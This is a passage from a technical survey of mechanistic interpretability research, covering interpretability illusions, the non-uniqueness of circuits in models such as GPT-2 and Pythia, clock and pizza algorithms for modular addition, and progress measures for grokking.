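In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling the MLP result an illusion. They argue that real inputs also make activations vary along disconnected directions, so a good direction can have a large disconnected part. Their counterexample is the three-unit network, in which the third unit clearly carries the signal. When they remove the disconnected part of that unit's direction, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5.

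This counterexample depends on whether we rescale the part that remains, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, to length 1. Wu and colleagues don't rescale it, and they say that doing so would make the loss larger. In this network, however, rescaling removes the loss, since patching along $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$ gives 5 again. The misleading direction also passes the check after rescaling, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. We therefore can't use the toy network to judge whether the check works in a real MLP.

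Their objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The MLP patch flips only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can halve the logit difference without changing a single answer. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several components often share a function and that three with an effect of this size would together flip the answer. Both points are fair, but the 4.2% is the relevant number for a claim about accuracy.

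Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the patch. One interpretation is that the MLP contains two directions that both carry the name's position and normally cancel out, in which case the patch has revealed something true about the model. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but find it unlikely, partly because they could find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which means the direction doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned. Under either interpretation, the MLP as a whole does not help produce the model's right answers, so the patch is no evidence that accuracy depends on it.

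### Readable attention patterns

Attention patterns are easy to plot and often look meaningful. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, examined how far to trust them, using strings with several types of bracket and a limit on nesting depth. In these strings, "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not. To predict a closing bracket, a model must know the type of the last bracket still open, so one might expect a head to attend to that bracket.

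Wen and colleagues proved that no such head is necessary. Their theorem covers two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. Under mild conditions, such a model can predict optimally at every length only if matched pairs cancel out in the second layer. Cancellation is also sufficient if a suitable MLP follows the attention.

The reason is that a matched pair has no bearing on what comes next. Suppose the second layer's attention output is $v$ for some string, and inserting a matched pair adds $s$. After $\beta$ insertions and normalisation, the output is

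$$\frac{v + \beta s}{\lVert v + \beta s \rVert}.$$

If $s$ is not zero, this approaches $s/\lVert s \rVert$ as $\beta$ grows. The information about the open bracket was in $v$, so the model loses it.

This condition barely constrains where a head attends. Even uniform attention, which gives every earlier position the same weight, can satisfy it. If each closing bracket contributes the exact negative of its opening partner, "(" and ")" cancel in an average over "[()", leaving only the contribution of "[". Wen and colleagues confirmed that models with fixed uniform attention exceed 99% accuracy.

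Ordinary training also produced varied attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head models on strings with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most did not attend to the last open bracket. On one test string, the average squared difference between the attention patterns of two seeds was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. It was only 0.24 in one design that fixed the first layer's output, so the amount of variation depends heavily on the architecture.

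An attention pattern can also look meaningful but have nothing to do with the task. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to copy its input, and it reached over 96% accuracy. One layer attended mainly to closing brackets and another avoided one type of bracket, but neither pattern helps with copying. The token to copy is already in the residual stream at its own position, so the model can do the task without attention. In another four-layer copying model, some heads attended to the current position, which is useful, and others to closing brackets.

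Wen and colleagues base their argument for this on what copying requires. The direct way to check a particular head is to replace its attention weights with uniform ones, or with the weights from another input, and see whether accuracy changes. Even if it does, that doesn't show that the head helps in the way its attention pattern suggests, because some heads in Li and colleagues' parenthesis models track the nesting rule but suppress it.

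Inspecting a single weight matrix can also mislead. Wen and colleagues proved that two transformers that compute different functions can share any one chosen weight matrix. They do not draw the same conclusion about circuits, which involve many parts of the model at once. Their measure of how well matched pairs cancel, which combines several parts, tracked accuracy on strings about 16 times longer than those in training. Penalising imbalance during training improved that accuracy.

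### Mappings that do the computation themselves

DAS assumes that a step of an algorithm corresponds to a direction, which makes the mapping between activations and algorithm linear. Causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, does not require a linear mapping. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, one can map any neural network to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated.

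This could happen even in an untrained network. Suppose the network gives every string of parentheses a different activation. A powerful enough mapping can identify the string from its activation and compute whether it is properly nested. When the test changes the answer to "not nested", the mapping can return an activation that makes the later layers output "invalid". The network then behaves exactly as the nesting algorithm predicts, even though only the mapping has computed whether the string is nested. This requires only that different strings have different activations and that each answer can be produced by some activation.

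Allowing only linear mappings blocks this trick, but may miss facts that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much added complexity a better fit justifies.

Linear mappings aren't automatically safe either, as the experiment with random MLP weights shows. They can also overfit. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues used a larger model, GPT-2 XL, and fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts, for instance to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that a direction fitted to just one pair can succeed by always making the model give the second fact's answer, in which case the algorithm it matches is completely uninteresting.

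Researchers can check a mapping by testing it on inputs it was not fitted to, and by fitting the same kind of mapping to a copy of the network with random weights. If the mapping fitted to the random copy does as well, the original mapping's success is not evidence of what the network learned.

### Several circuits that pass

Even if a researcher avoids all of these mistakes, the tests may not single out one circuit or one algorithm. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe a study in which Méloux and colleagues (2025) checked this by enumerating every candidate in small networks. The networks were MLPs, not transformers, trained on functions of true-or-false inputs. Méloux and colleagues found multiple circuits with zero error, multiple interpretations of a single circuit, and multiple algorithms that passed the causal tests on a single network.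 The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2, again on the indirect-object task. They used gradient descent to choose which connections to keep, setting all others to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of roughly 32,500, and shared 96, or 4.1% of the connections found in either. Each circuit preferred the right name to the repeated one on 100% of the test prompts. When either circuit was removed, the rest of the model did so on about 46%, slightly below chance. Both circuits therefore look both sufficient and necessary. Chen and colleagues also report a search that found 20 good circuits, and the part common to all of them shrank as more were found. They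 also report a circuit of three connections, none of which was indispensable.

They conclude that the model normally uses several mechanisms for the task, none of them merely a backup. The figures do rule out a simple backup, because the model fails when the first circuit is removed, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remain.

But this is also a reason to doubt that the second circuit is an independent mechanism inside the intact model. The 96 shared connections may be vital, or the second circuit may work only when the search has switched off everything that interferes with it. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal breaks the task, so passing that test is weaker evidence than it would be for a circuit found another way. With 32,500 connections to choose from, a search may be able to assemble a working circuit that the full model doesn't use as such, much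 as a flexible mapping can supply an algorithm. The result shows convincingly that the tests don't identify a unique circuit, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-2 normally runs several separate mechanisms.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that look different do different things. Their main task was a version of induction in which the model sees five tokens, a target, ten unrelated tokens and then the first five again, and must output the target. The rule is the same for common and rare tokens, so the researchers divided tokens into four bands by frequency in the training data and looked for a circuit in each band, and in a fifth condition that mixed the bands.

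They ran ACDC on five Pythia language models, of which only the two smallest, with 70 and 160 million parameters, count as small in this report. They extracted a circuit three times per condition, with new examples each time, for a total of 75 circuits. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six.

The circuits seemed to specialise by token frequency, judging by their connections. Two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. Overlap is the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuits for rare tokens were also larger in every model but the smallest.

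To see whether these differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the added connections did something special for rare tokens, say, they should have raised accuracy mainly on rare tokens. Instead, they helped almost equally everywhere:

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gain, own band | Accuracy gain, other bands |
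|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

Adding the same number of random connections gained only 1 to 3 points. The band-specific connections had 0% accuracy by themselves, and only 1–2% of them appeared in all three extractions. By contrast, a core of connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The 70-million-parameter model's results are hard to interpret because its accuracy on the task was only 30% to 67%, depending on the band.

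Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the models without using the circuits. They replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from another example. In the four larger models, the output followed the other example's target at least 94% of the time. Whether the two examples came from the same band made almost no difference.

Bayat Makou and colleagues call the mismatch "phantom specialization", meaning that the circuits differ in structure but the tests found no difference in what they compute. Some differences in performance remain, though. In the 160M model, circuits for rarer tokens scored 91.8% on more common tokens, while circuits for more common tokens scored 86.1% on rarer ones. In the 1.4B model, the gap was 20 points. They attribute this to the rare-token circuits being larger, which is plausible since the pattern did not carry over to a second task where those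 circuits weren't consistently larger.

They also argue that the small own-band advantage in the table is an effect of resample ablation, not of the model, because it is not statistically significant with zero or mean ablation. This is less convincing, because zero ablation left the three largest models with almost no accuracy to compare. With mean ablation, their own-band advantage was larger, at 5 to 7 points, though too noisy to be significant. A weak specialisation could therefore still exist. The circuits also combine all token positions, which could hide a difference in where the model uses a connection.

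The second task was subject–verb agreement, in which the model chooses between "is" and "are". Band-specific connections again gave other bands 94% to 99% of the benefit they gave their own.

Scoring by component would have hidden much of this, because it also keeps connections that the circuit omits. Scoring the connections common to all five conditions this way raised accuracy by 22 points in the 70M model and by 85 points in the 1.4B model, from about 12% to about 97%. Those connections were far from sufficient on their own, and the gains came from the extra ones.

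### A control with two real mechanisms

A method that never finds functional differences would also have produced these results. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a task that requires two different computations. The first token of the prompt is a cue. After one cue the model must answer by induction, and after the other it must ignore the context and look up the query token in a fixed table it memorised in training.

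They trained ten four-layer transformers from scratch, and seven learned both rules with at least 99% accuracy. In six of those, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the opposite. This showed that the two rules relied on different parts of the model before any search for circuits began.

The circuit search then found the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on each other's examples. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, not much more than the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

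This makes it much less likely that the method missed two separate mechanisms in Pythia. However, this is an easy case, because one rule depends on attention and the other on MLPs, and Bayat Makou and colleagues used only models with a clean separation. Two algorithms that share most of their heads would be harder to tell apart.

### Whether a circuit has to be unique

These results show that we can't call a particular list of connections *the* circuit for a task. I don't think they rule out that a circuit explains accuracy, but how much of that claim still holds depends on why there are several circuits.

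The circuits in the Pythia study mostly look like different samples of one mechanism. The heads that carry out ordinary induction were concentrated among the connections common to all conditions. The results therefore still support the claim that the model's accuracy on the copying task depends on this mechanism, but they don't support conclusions about a connection that appeared in only one extraction. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three extractions and keeping the connections that appear in most of them.

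A model could also contain two separate mechanisms that can each do the task alone, in which case an explanation that named only one would be incomplete. Redundancy does occur on a smaller scale, for example among the attention heads that handle borrowing in some subtraction models. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't settle whether Pythia has separate mechanisms that can each do the task.

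Two algorithms that fit the same circuit predict the same accuracy if they give the same answer on every input. For example, "at least one but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" describe the same function, so choosing between them matters only for a claim about the intermediate steps. Equal-Count and Nested, however, give different answers on some strings, and a circuit compatible with both doesn't yet explain the model's accuracy on those strings.

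Non-uniqueness most weakens explanations of why one model is more accurate than another. Two extractions from the same 160M Pythia model, on the same kind of input, had an overlap of 0.589. If a researcher extracts one circuit from each of two models and finds that they share 60% of their connections, the difference could therefore be noise. The researcher would need to repeat the extraction within each model to learn how much of the difference is noise, and then show that the connections that consistently differ affect the answers on which the models disagree.

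## Whether equally accurate models share a circuit

Repeated searches of a single model can return different circuits, so two models whose circuits differ don't necessarily compute differently. But some differences between equally accurate models are too large to be noise. These models often perform the same steps with different attention heads, or different numbers of heads, and sometimes the steps themselves differ.

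### Twenty-seven accurate arithmetic models

The best evidence for a shared circuit comes from Quirke and colleagues, who trained 16 models to add, 7 to subtract and 23 to do both. Of these 46 models, 29 made fewer than ten errors per million questions on each operation they had learned: 13 addition models, 14 mixed models and 2 subtraction models.

An automated search then looked for the parts of the addition algorithm in each model. For every subtask and digit, it looked for a node (one attention head or MLP layer at one token position) that attended to the right digits, at a position where its result could still be used. The node's outputs also had to have the expected structure, such as three separate clusters for the three values of the carry. The nodes had to come in a workable order too, since a model can't combine two carries before computing them. A six-digit model had to satisfy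 more than 30 such constraints. Finally, the researchers ablated each candidate node to check that this caused the predicted errors.

All 27 accurate addition and mixed models had a node for every required subtask, in a valid order. Quirke and colleagues call this common structure a skeleton. The heads that perform the subtasks vary between models. Some models split a subtask between two heads or also compute the simple carry, which the three-valued carry makes redundant. Two six-digit addition models with the same design and amount of training but different seeds made no errors in a million questions, though one used 28 attention-head nodes and the other used 35.

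The 27 models provide fewer than 27 independent cases. Ten of the 14 mixed models began training with weights copied from an accurate addition model, so they already had an addition circuit. The 27 models also share only three seeds, and the seed usually changes together with the number of digits. The comparison therefore covers different model sizes better than different random starts.

### Changing one carry

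The search can't show that the nodes work together to carry a 1 across several 9s. Quirke and colleagues tested this with activation patching in four models, a six-digit and an eight-digit version of both the addition and the mixed model. They inserted activations from inputs that changed only the carry that decides a particular digit. For example, in 555 + 446 = 1001, removing the carry into the hundreds should change that digit from 0 to 9 and leave the others unchanged. The patches changed only the affected digit, and control patches from inputs with the same carry did not change it.

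They also moved the carry signal gradually from "no carry" to "carry". The answer digit switched at one point, so the final step treats the carry as a yes-or-no value. This happened in addition models of five sizes, from 5 to 13 digits, and in the mixed models.

The written algorithm resolves every carry by the equals sign, but in the trained models, linear probes found the resolved carry only when the model was about to write the digit that needed it. Quirke and colleagues also did not find a head that selects which digit pair decides the carry. Their results show that the correct carry is present when needed and changes the answer, but they do not show how the model resolves it.

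They also tested the circuits as a whole by keeping only the nodes the search had found. The five-digit addition model kept 94% of its accuracy with these nodes and none with random nodes. The circuits in the six- and eight-digit mixed models retained 89% and 92% of the models' accuracy on addition.

The same circuits did badly on subtraction. In the six-digit mixed model, the circuit retained about 0.5 of the accuracy on questions with positive answers and 0.37 on those with negative answers. It always got the sign right but got particular digits wrong. It lacked a group of last-layer attention heads that deliver the borrow, the subtraction counterpart of the carry. The search had missed these heads because they do the same job, so ablating any one of them had almost no effect. Patching them as a group, however, flipped the digit every time. Restoring about ten heads raised the retained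 accuracy to at least 0.94, whereas adding random nodes made little difference until there were about 80.

Redundancy varies between models, which complicates comparisons of their circuits. Three heads deliver the borrow in the six-digit mixed model, but a single head does most of this in the eight-digit one. Ablating one component at a time would reveal the single head but miss the three, so the circuits would appear to differ when only their redundancy does. The evidence for these repairs comes from one seed per model.

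### One head in one run, five in another

Language models that differ only in their seed can look much less alike. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on indirect object identification. In these runs, the seed also determines the order of the training data.

Each test used two prompts that differed in which name was repeated, so that one called for "Mary" and the other for "John". The researchers ran the model on one prompt but replaced the last-token outputs of a chosen set of heads with those from the other prompt. The swap succeeded if the model then scored the other prompt's answer higher than the original answer. A set of heads counted as sufficient if the swap succeeded on more than 90% of 1,000 prompt pairs.

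All ten runs were 91% to 99% accurate, but the smallest sufficient set varied:

| Smallest sufficient set | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 1 head | 2 |
| 2 heads | 4 |
| 3 heads | 3 |
| 5 heads (smallest found) | 1 |

The first three rows are exact for these prompts, because He and colleagues tried every head on its own and every pair. In the last row's run, no pair was sufficient, but the search didn't cover every larger set, so it could have missed a sufficient set of three or four heads.

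These sets are much smaller than the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small because they include only the heads whose outputs at the last token can switch the answer while the rest of the model keeps running. They exclude heads that detect the repeated name earlier in the sentence. So when one head is enough to switch the answer in a run, that head still doesn't do the whole task alone.

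The set of heads also changed within a single run. From step 20,000 to the end of training at step 143,000, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%, but the smallest sufficient set found changed size twelve times between successive checkpoints, ranging from one head to five. The share of prompts on which the best single head could switch the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

Different seeds don't always produce this much variety. He and colleagues also tested five models that had GPT-2 small's architecture and shared a training recipe but used different seeds. Each needed exactly two heads, while GPT-2 small needed three. Among 30 small recurrent networks that all had 100% accuracy on a parity task, the smallest sufficient set had two hidden units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

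### Circuit claims near a threshold

The size of the smallest sufficient set can exaggerate small differences. Suppose a set is sufficient if it succeeds on at least 90% of prompts. If the best single head succeeds on 90.5% in one model and 89.5% in another, the first model needs one head and the second needs at least two, though their success rates are nearly identical. He et al. worked out how much evidence it takes to settle such a claim.

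Let $\mu$ be the true success rate of the best set, $\tau$ the threshold it must exceed, and $\alpha$ the highest acceptable chance of a false claim. A test that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu,\tau)}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(\mu,\tau) = \mu\ln\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}$$

interventions. The quantity $\mathrm{kl}(\mu,\tau)$ measures how much one trial helps to distinguish a success rate of $\mu$ from a rate of $\tau$. When the two are close, it is roughly $(\mu-\tau)^2/(2\tau(1-\tau))$, so a gap one tenth as large needs about 100 times as many trials. With $\tau = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the minimum is about 180 interventions if the true rate is 95%, but about 21,000 if it is 90.5%.

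Researchers more commonly estimate the success rate on a batch of prompts and check whether it exceeds the threshold. When He and colleagues did this with 100 prompts in the GPT-2 models, they accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point. This is unsurprising, since an estimate near 90% from 100 prompts has a standard error of 3 points, six times the gap. With 2,000 prompts, they still accepted 16% of such claims. With their own test, which keeps sampling until the evidence is strong enough, they accepted none in 3,600 trials.

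For the ten Pythia runs, this means that the success rates matter more than whether a circuit is counted as having one head, two or three. The best single head could switch 99.4% of the answers in one run but only 23.6% in another, and neither sampling error nor the choice of threshold can explain that gap. Similarly, some of the twelve changes in size during training may be small movements across the 90% line, but the fall from 93% to 29% is too large for that.

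### The clock and the pizza

In the arithmetic and language models, different heads could still be carrying out the same steps. For modular addition, the steps themselves appear to differ between models. Sums in modular addition wrap around like the hours on a clock, so with a modulus of 12, 10 + 5 = 3.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer did this. The model places each number $a$ on a circle at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$, $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. It uses several circles with different frequencies, which is why researchers call this the Fourier method. The model adds the angles of the two numbers using identities such as

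$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb.$$

Each candidate answer $c$ then gets a logit of $\cos w(a+b-c)$ from each circle, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the clock and found a second one, the pizza. Instead of adding the angles, a pizza model averages the two points:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\cos wa + \cos wb,\ \sin wa + \sin wb\big) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\big).$$

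The average points in the direction of half the summed angle, or in the opposite direction. The MLP then doubles the angle, which removes this ambiguity. One way to do so uses the approximation $\lvert\cos t\rvert - \lvert\sin t\rvert \approx \cos 2t$, and MLPs can easily compute absolute values. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by going through the MLP's outputs for every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) goes further and explains how the MLP does it, as a form of numerical integration. The resulting logit is

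$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The first factor is the pizza algorithm's weakness. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre of the circle, so the average doesn't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, which has no exact opposites, but for numbers 29 apart the factor is only 0.03 on a circle with $k=1$. It is 0.999 on a circle with $k=2$, so a second circle can compensate for the first. When they kept only one circle in a pizza model, accuracy fell from 100% to 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. A clock model with three circles stayed at 100%.

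This weakness also distinguishes the pizza method from the clock method, because the logit of the right answer depends on the difference between the two input numbers in a pizza model but not in a clock model. Zhong and colleagues scored models from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less dependence on this difference. A model with constant attention scored 0.17, and an ordinary transformer scored 0.85. In the model with constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits of an isolated circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

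They then varied the strength of attention between these two extremes. Models tended to learn the clock when attention was strong and the pizza when it was weak. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to attention's ability to multiply, which the clock requires. Wider models needed stronger attention to learn the clock. Some models seemed to combine the two methods, using different circles for each. Many fitted neither description, since only 34% of the one-layer models with perfect accuracy had embeddings that passed the test for circles. In models with two to four layers, 6% to 12% did.

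### Attempts to unify the two methods

Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks use the same method for modular addition and the composition of permutations, representing each element as a linear operator. Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found a different mechanism, based on sets of related elements called cosets.

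*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) builds on the coset result and compares the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency in a trained network works like one of these divisions, but less precisely. It narrows the sum to candidates that are close together on that frequency's circle, and only the right answer scores highly on every circle.

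McCracken and colleagues also calculated how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network picks $m$ frequencies at random for a modulus $n$. With a probability of at least $\rho$, the right answer's logit exceeds every other by more than a fraction $\delta$ of its own value if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For a modulus of $n = 59$, a 90% probability and a margin of one tenth, five frequencies are enough, which is within the range of three to eight that Nanda and colleagues found. Multiplying the modulus by ten raises the number to only seven. In trained clock, pizza and MLP models, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

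The strongest evidence for the unified account comes from individual neurons. In the first layer of clock, pizza and plain MLP networks, the input to most neurons is the sum of two waves of the same frequency, one depending on $a$ and the other on $b$. McCracken and colleagues replaced MLP neurons with fitted waves of this kind without reducing accuracy. In deeper transformers, they needed a more complicated wave after the first layer.

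The unified account describes what the methods have in common, but the clock and the pizza still differ measurably. Two models that both fit the account can have different confidence in the same answer, and removing all but three circles can lower one model's accuracy by about 9 percentage points without lowering the other's. Whether they use "the same algorithm" therefore depends on which of these facts the algorithm is meant to explain.

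### Competing induction circuits

Two models can also use the same algorithm in different layers. Induction needs one head that records the preceding token and a later head that finds the match. In a model with three layers of one head each, these heads can be in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three arrangements occur in simplified models without MLPs, depending on the initial weights.

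The size of a circuit's initial weights only partly predicts whether it wins. Musat and colleagues varied the initial strength of the matching steps in two of the circuits. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 usually won if it started strong, but the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needed both circuits to start strong.

They suggest this happens because the circuits interfere with each other. The two circuits that begin in layer 1 can share its head, while the one in layers 2 and 3 needs layer 2 to do something different. If the circuit in layers 2 and 3 starts strong, it holds back the one in layers 1 and 3, which gives the one in layers 1 and 2 a chance to win. This interpretation fits the training curves and the pattern of which circuits win, but they did not prove it.

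*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar case in an ordinary comparison of seeds. The model from one seed reached comparable accuracy on widely separated brackets, but its first attention layer had specialised instead of its second.

### Algorithmic cores

One response to this variety is to compare subspaces of the activations instead of heads, as Schiffman (2026) does in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*. A core is a small set of directions that is necessary and sufficient for the task. To find a core, Schiffman looks for directions along which the activations vary a lot and to which the output is sensitive, then tests them by ablation.

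The simplest test used three one-layer transformers trained with different seeds on a four-state Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the current one. Schiffman found a three-dimensional core in each model's 64-dimensional hidden state. Keeping only the core preserved accuracy, and removing it reduced accuracy to chance. The three cores pointed in almost perpendicular directions, but a linear map could turn one into another with correlations of about 0.99.

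This agreement is less surprising than it looks, because a model only has to distinguish four current tokens to predict well. Four points span at most three dimensions, and a linear map with a shift can turn any four points that span all three into any other four. If each core encodes little besides the current token, the cores are bound to match. Schiffman also fitted a rule for how each core changes from one token to the next and recovered the properties of the true chain. But any good encoding of the current token would give this result, because the test sequences themselves follow the chain. The experiment still shows that every model relies on this information, and that different models can store it in completely different directions.

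Modular addition is a better test because the task constrains the method less. In three two-layer transformers with a modulus of 53, adding 1 to an input rotated the core, as a circular representation requires, but the frequencies differed between seeds.

Redundancy also grew after the models had learned the task. With continued weight decay, a penalty that grows with the squares of the weights, the cores expanded from about 15 dimensions to 50. The number of dimensions needed to do the task stayed about the same, but Schiffman had to remove more dimensions to make the models fail. Schiffman attributes the expansion to the smaller penalty on a signal that is spread out. The penalty is proportional to $1^2 = 1$ if one frequency supplies a signal of size 1, but to $4 \times (1/4)^2 = 1/4$ if four frequencies supply a quarter each. Two models with the same accuracy and algorithm can therefore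 react very differently to the same ablation because one trained for longer.

### Algorithm, information flow and heads

Many of these findings are compatible because they describe models at different levels. The most abstract level is the algorithm, which for indirect object identification is to find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. The next level is the information flow from the second "John", where the model detects the repetition, to the final token, where that information directs the copying of "Mary". The most detailed level is the particular heads that perform each step.

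Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked information flow in Pythia-160m, the model whose smallest sufficient set He and colleagues saw change so often. They too found that heads gained and lost functions during training. One head in layer 4 began copying names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training.

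At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues used path patching to measure three links: from the heads that detect repetition to the heads that steer attention, from those to the heads that copy names, and from the name-copying heads to the answer. Each link generally accounted for more than half of the effect it could have had, and the last for more than 70%. These shares stayed stable even as individual heads joined and left the circuit. Because Tigges and colleagues chose the heads at each checkpoint by function, the circuit counts as unchanged when a new head takes over copying names. Choosing heads this way is right for comparing routes, but it can't show whether the heads are the same.

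He et al. did not work out what their sufficient sets compute, so the ten Pythia runs may all follow this route with different heads. Results from larger models make a shared route more plausible. Schiffman examined six language models from four families, but only GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, is a small model. In each model, one core at the repeated name influenced another at the final token. A linear map fitted to one model predicted on average 60% of this influence in another. A map fitted to the same model predicted 77%, and a shuffled control predicted 0%.

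Some differences extend above the level of heads. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) devised a way to test whether two models share an algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit. Two models score close to 1 if a model's activations are no more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other model, and 0 if its own variants are always more similar.

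Sun and Toneva first tried this on 600 transformers built to follow six known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, but pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high and pairs with different algorithms scored low. The average score was 0.43 between two algorithms that both sort the list, and 0.01 between one that sorts and one that counts. On indirect object identification, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, both of which included larger models. Between the two families, it was only 0.13.

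A known difference between the families may contribute to this. Both contain heads that lower the score of a name that has already appeared. In GPT-2 small, these heads, called negative name movers, work against the right answer. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia they lower the score of the wrong name, which helps. Both families still discard the repeated name, so they share an algorithm when it is described broadly, but not when the description includes how each step affects the scores.

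How closely a circuit must be examined depends on the claim about accuracy. Quirke and colleagues' models support the claim that accurate addition depends on the resolved carry, whichever heads deliver it. But predicting how much accuracy Pythia-160m would lose without its name-copying head in layer 4 requires examining that particular training run at a particular checkpoint, because the answer could be very different after 20 billion tokens than after 40 billion.

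## Whether better circuits go with higher accuracy

Equally accurate models can use different heads, so a list of heads says little about accuracy. A circuit could still explain why one model is more accurate than another if the more accurate model has a better version of it. Researchers have measured "better" in at least five ways:

- Strength is how well the key heads do their job, such as how sharply an induction head attends to the right token.
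- Completeness is whether the circuit has every part and connection the task requires. (Wang and colleagues used the word for something else, namely whether a circuit and its model respond alike to damage.)
- Share is how much of the output comes from the circuit instead of from memorised answers or other mechanisms.
- Size is the number of connections, and smaller usually counts as better.
- Stability is whether the model relies on the same connections for different kinds of input.

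These measures can disagree. If a model splits one head's work evenly between two heads, the strongest head becomes half as strong and the circuit grows, but the answers may stay the same. Something like this happened in the Pythia-160m run that He and colleagues followed. The best single head became much less able to switch the answer, but accuracy stayed high.

### A circuit that forms before accuracy rises

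The best-known case of a circuit improving during training comes from modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the other 70%. Its accuracy on these unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

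The finished network uses the Fourier method with five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues used this fact to track the circuit at earlier points in training. They wrote the logits $z$ as a sum of waves in the two inputs and separated them into three parts:

$$z = z_{\text{constant}} + z_{\text{key}} + z_{\text{rest}},$$

where $z_{\text{key}}$ contains the waves that the Fourier method produces at the key frequencies. With $L$ as the usual loss, the two measures are

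$$L_{\text{restricted}} = L(z_{\text{constant}} + z_{\text{key}}), \qquad L_{\text{excluded}} = L_{\text{train}}(z - z_{\text{key}}).$$

A low restricted loss means that the circuit's output is enough to give the right answers. A high excluded loss on the training pairs means that the network's answers to those pairs depend on the circuit.

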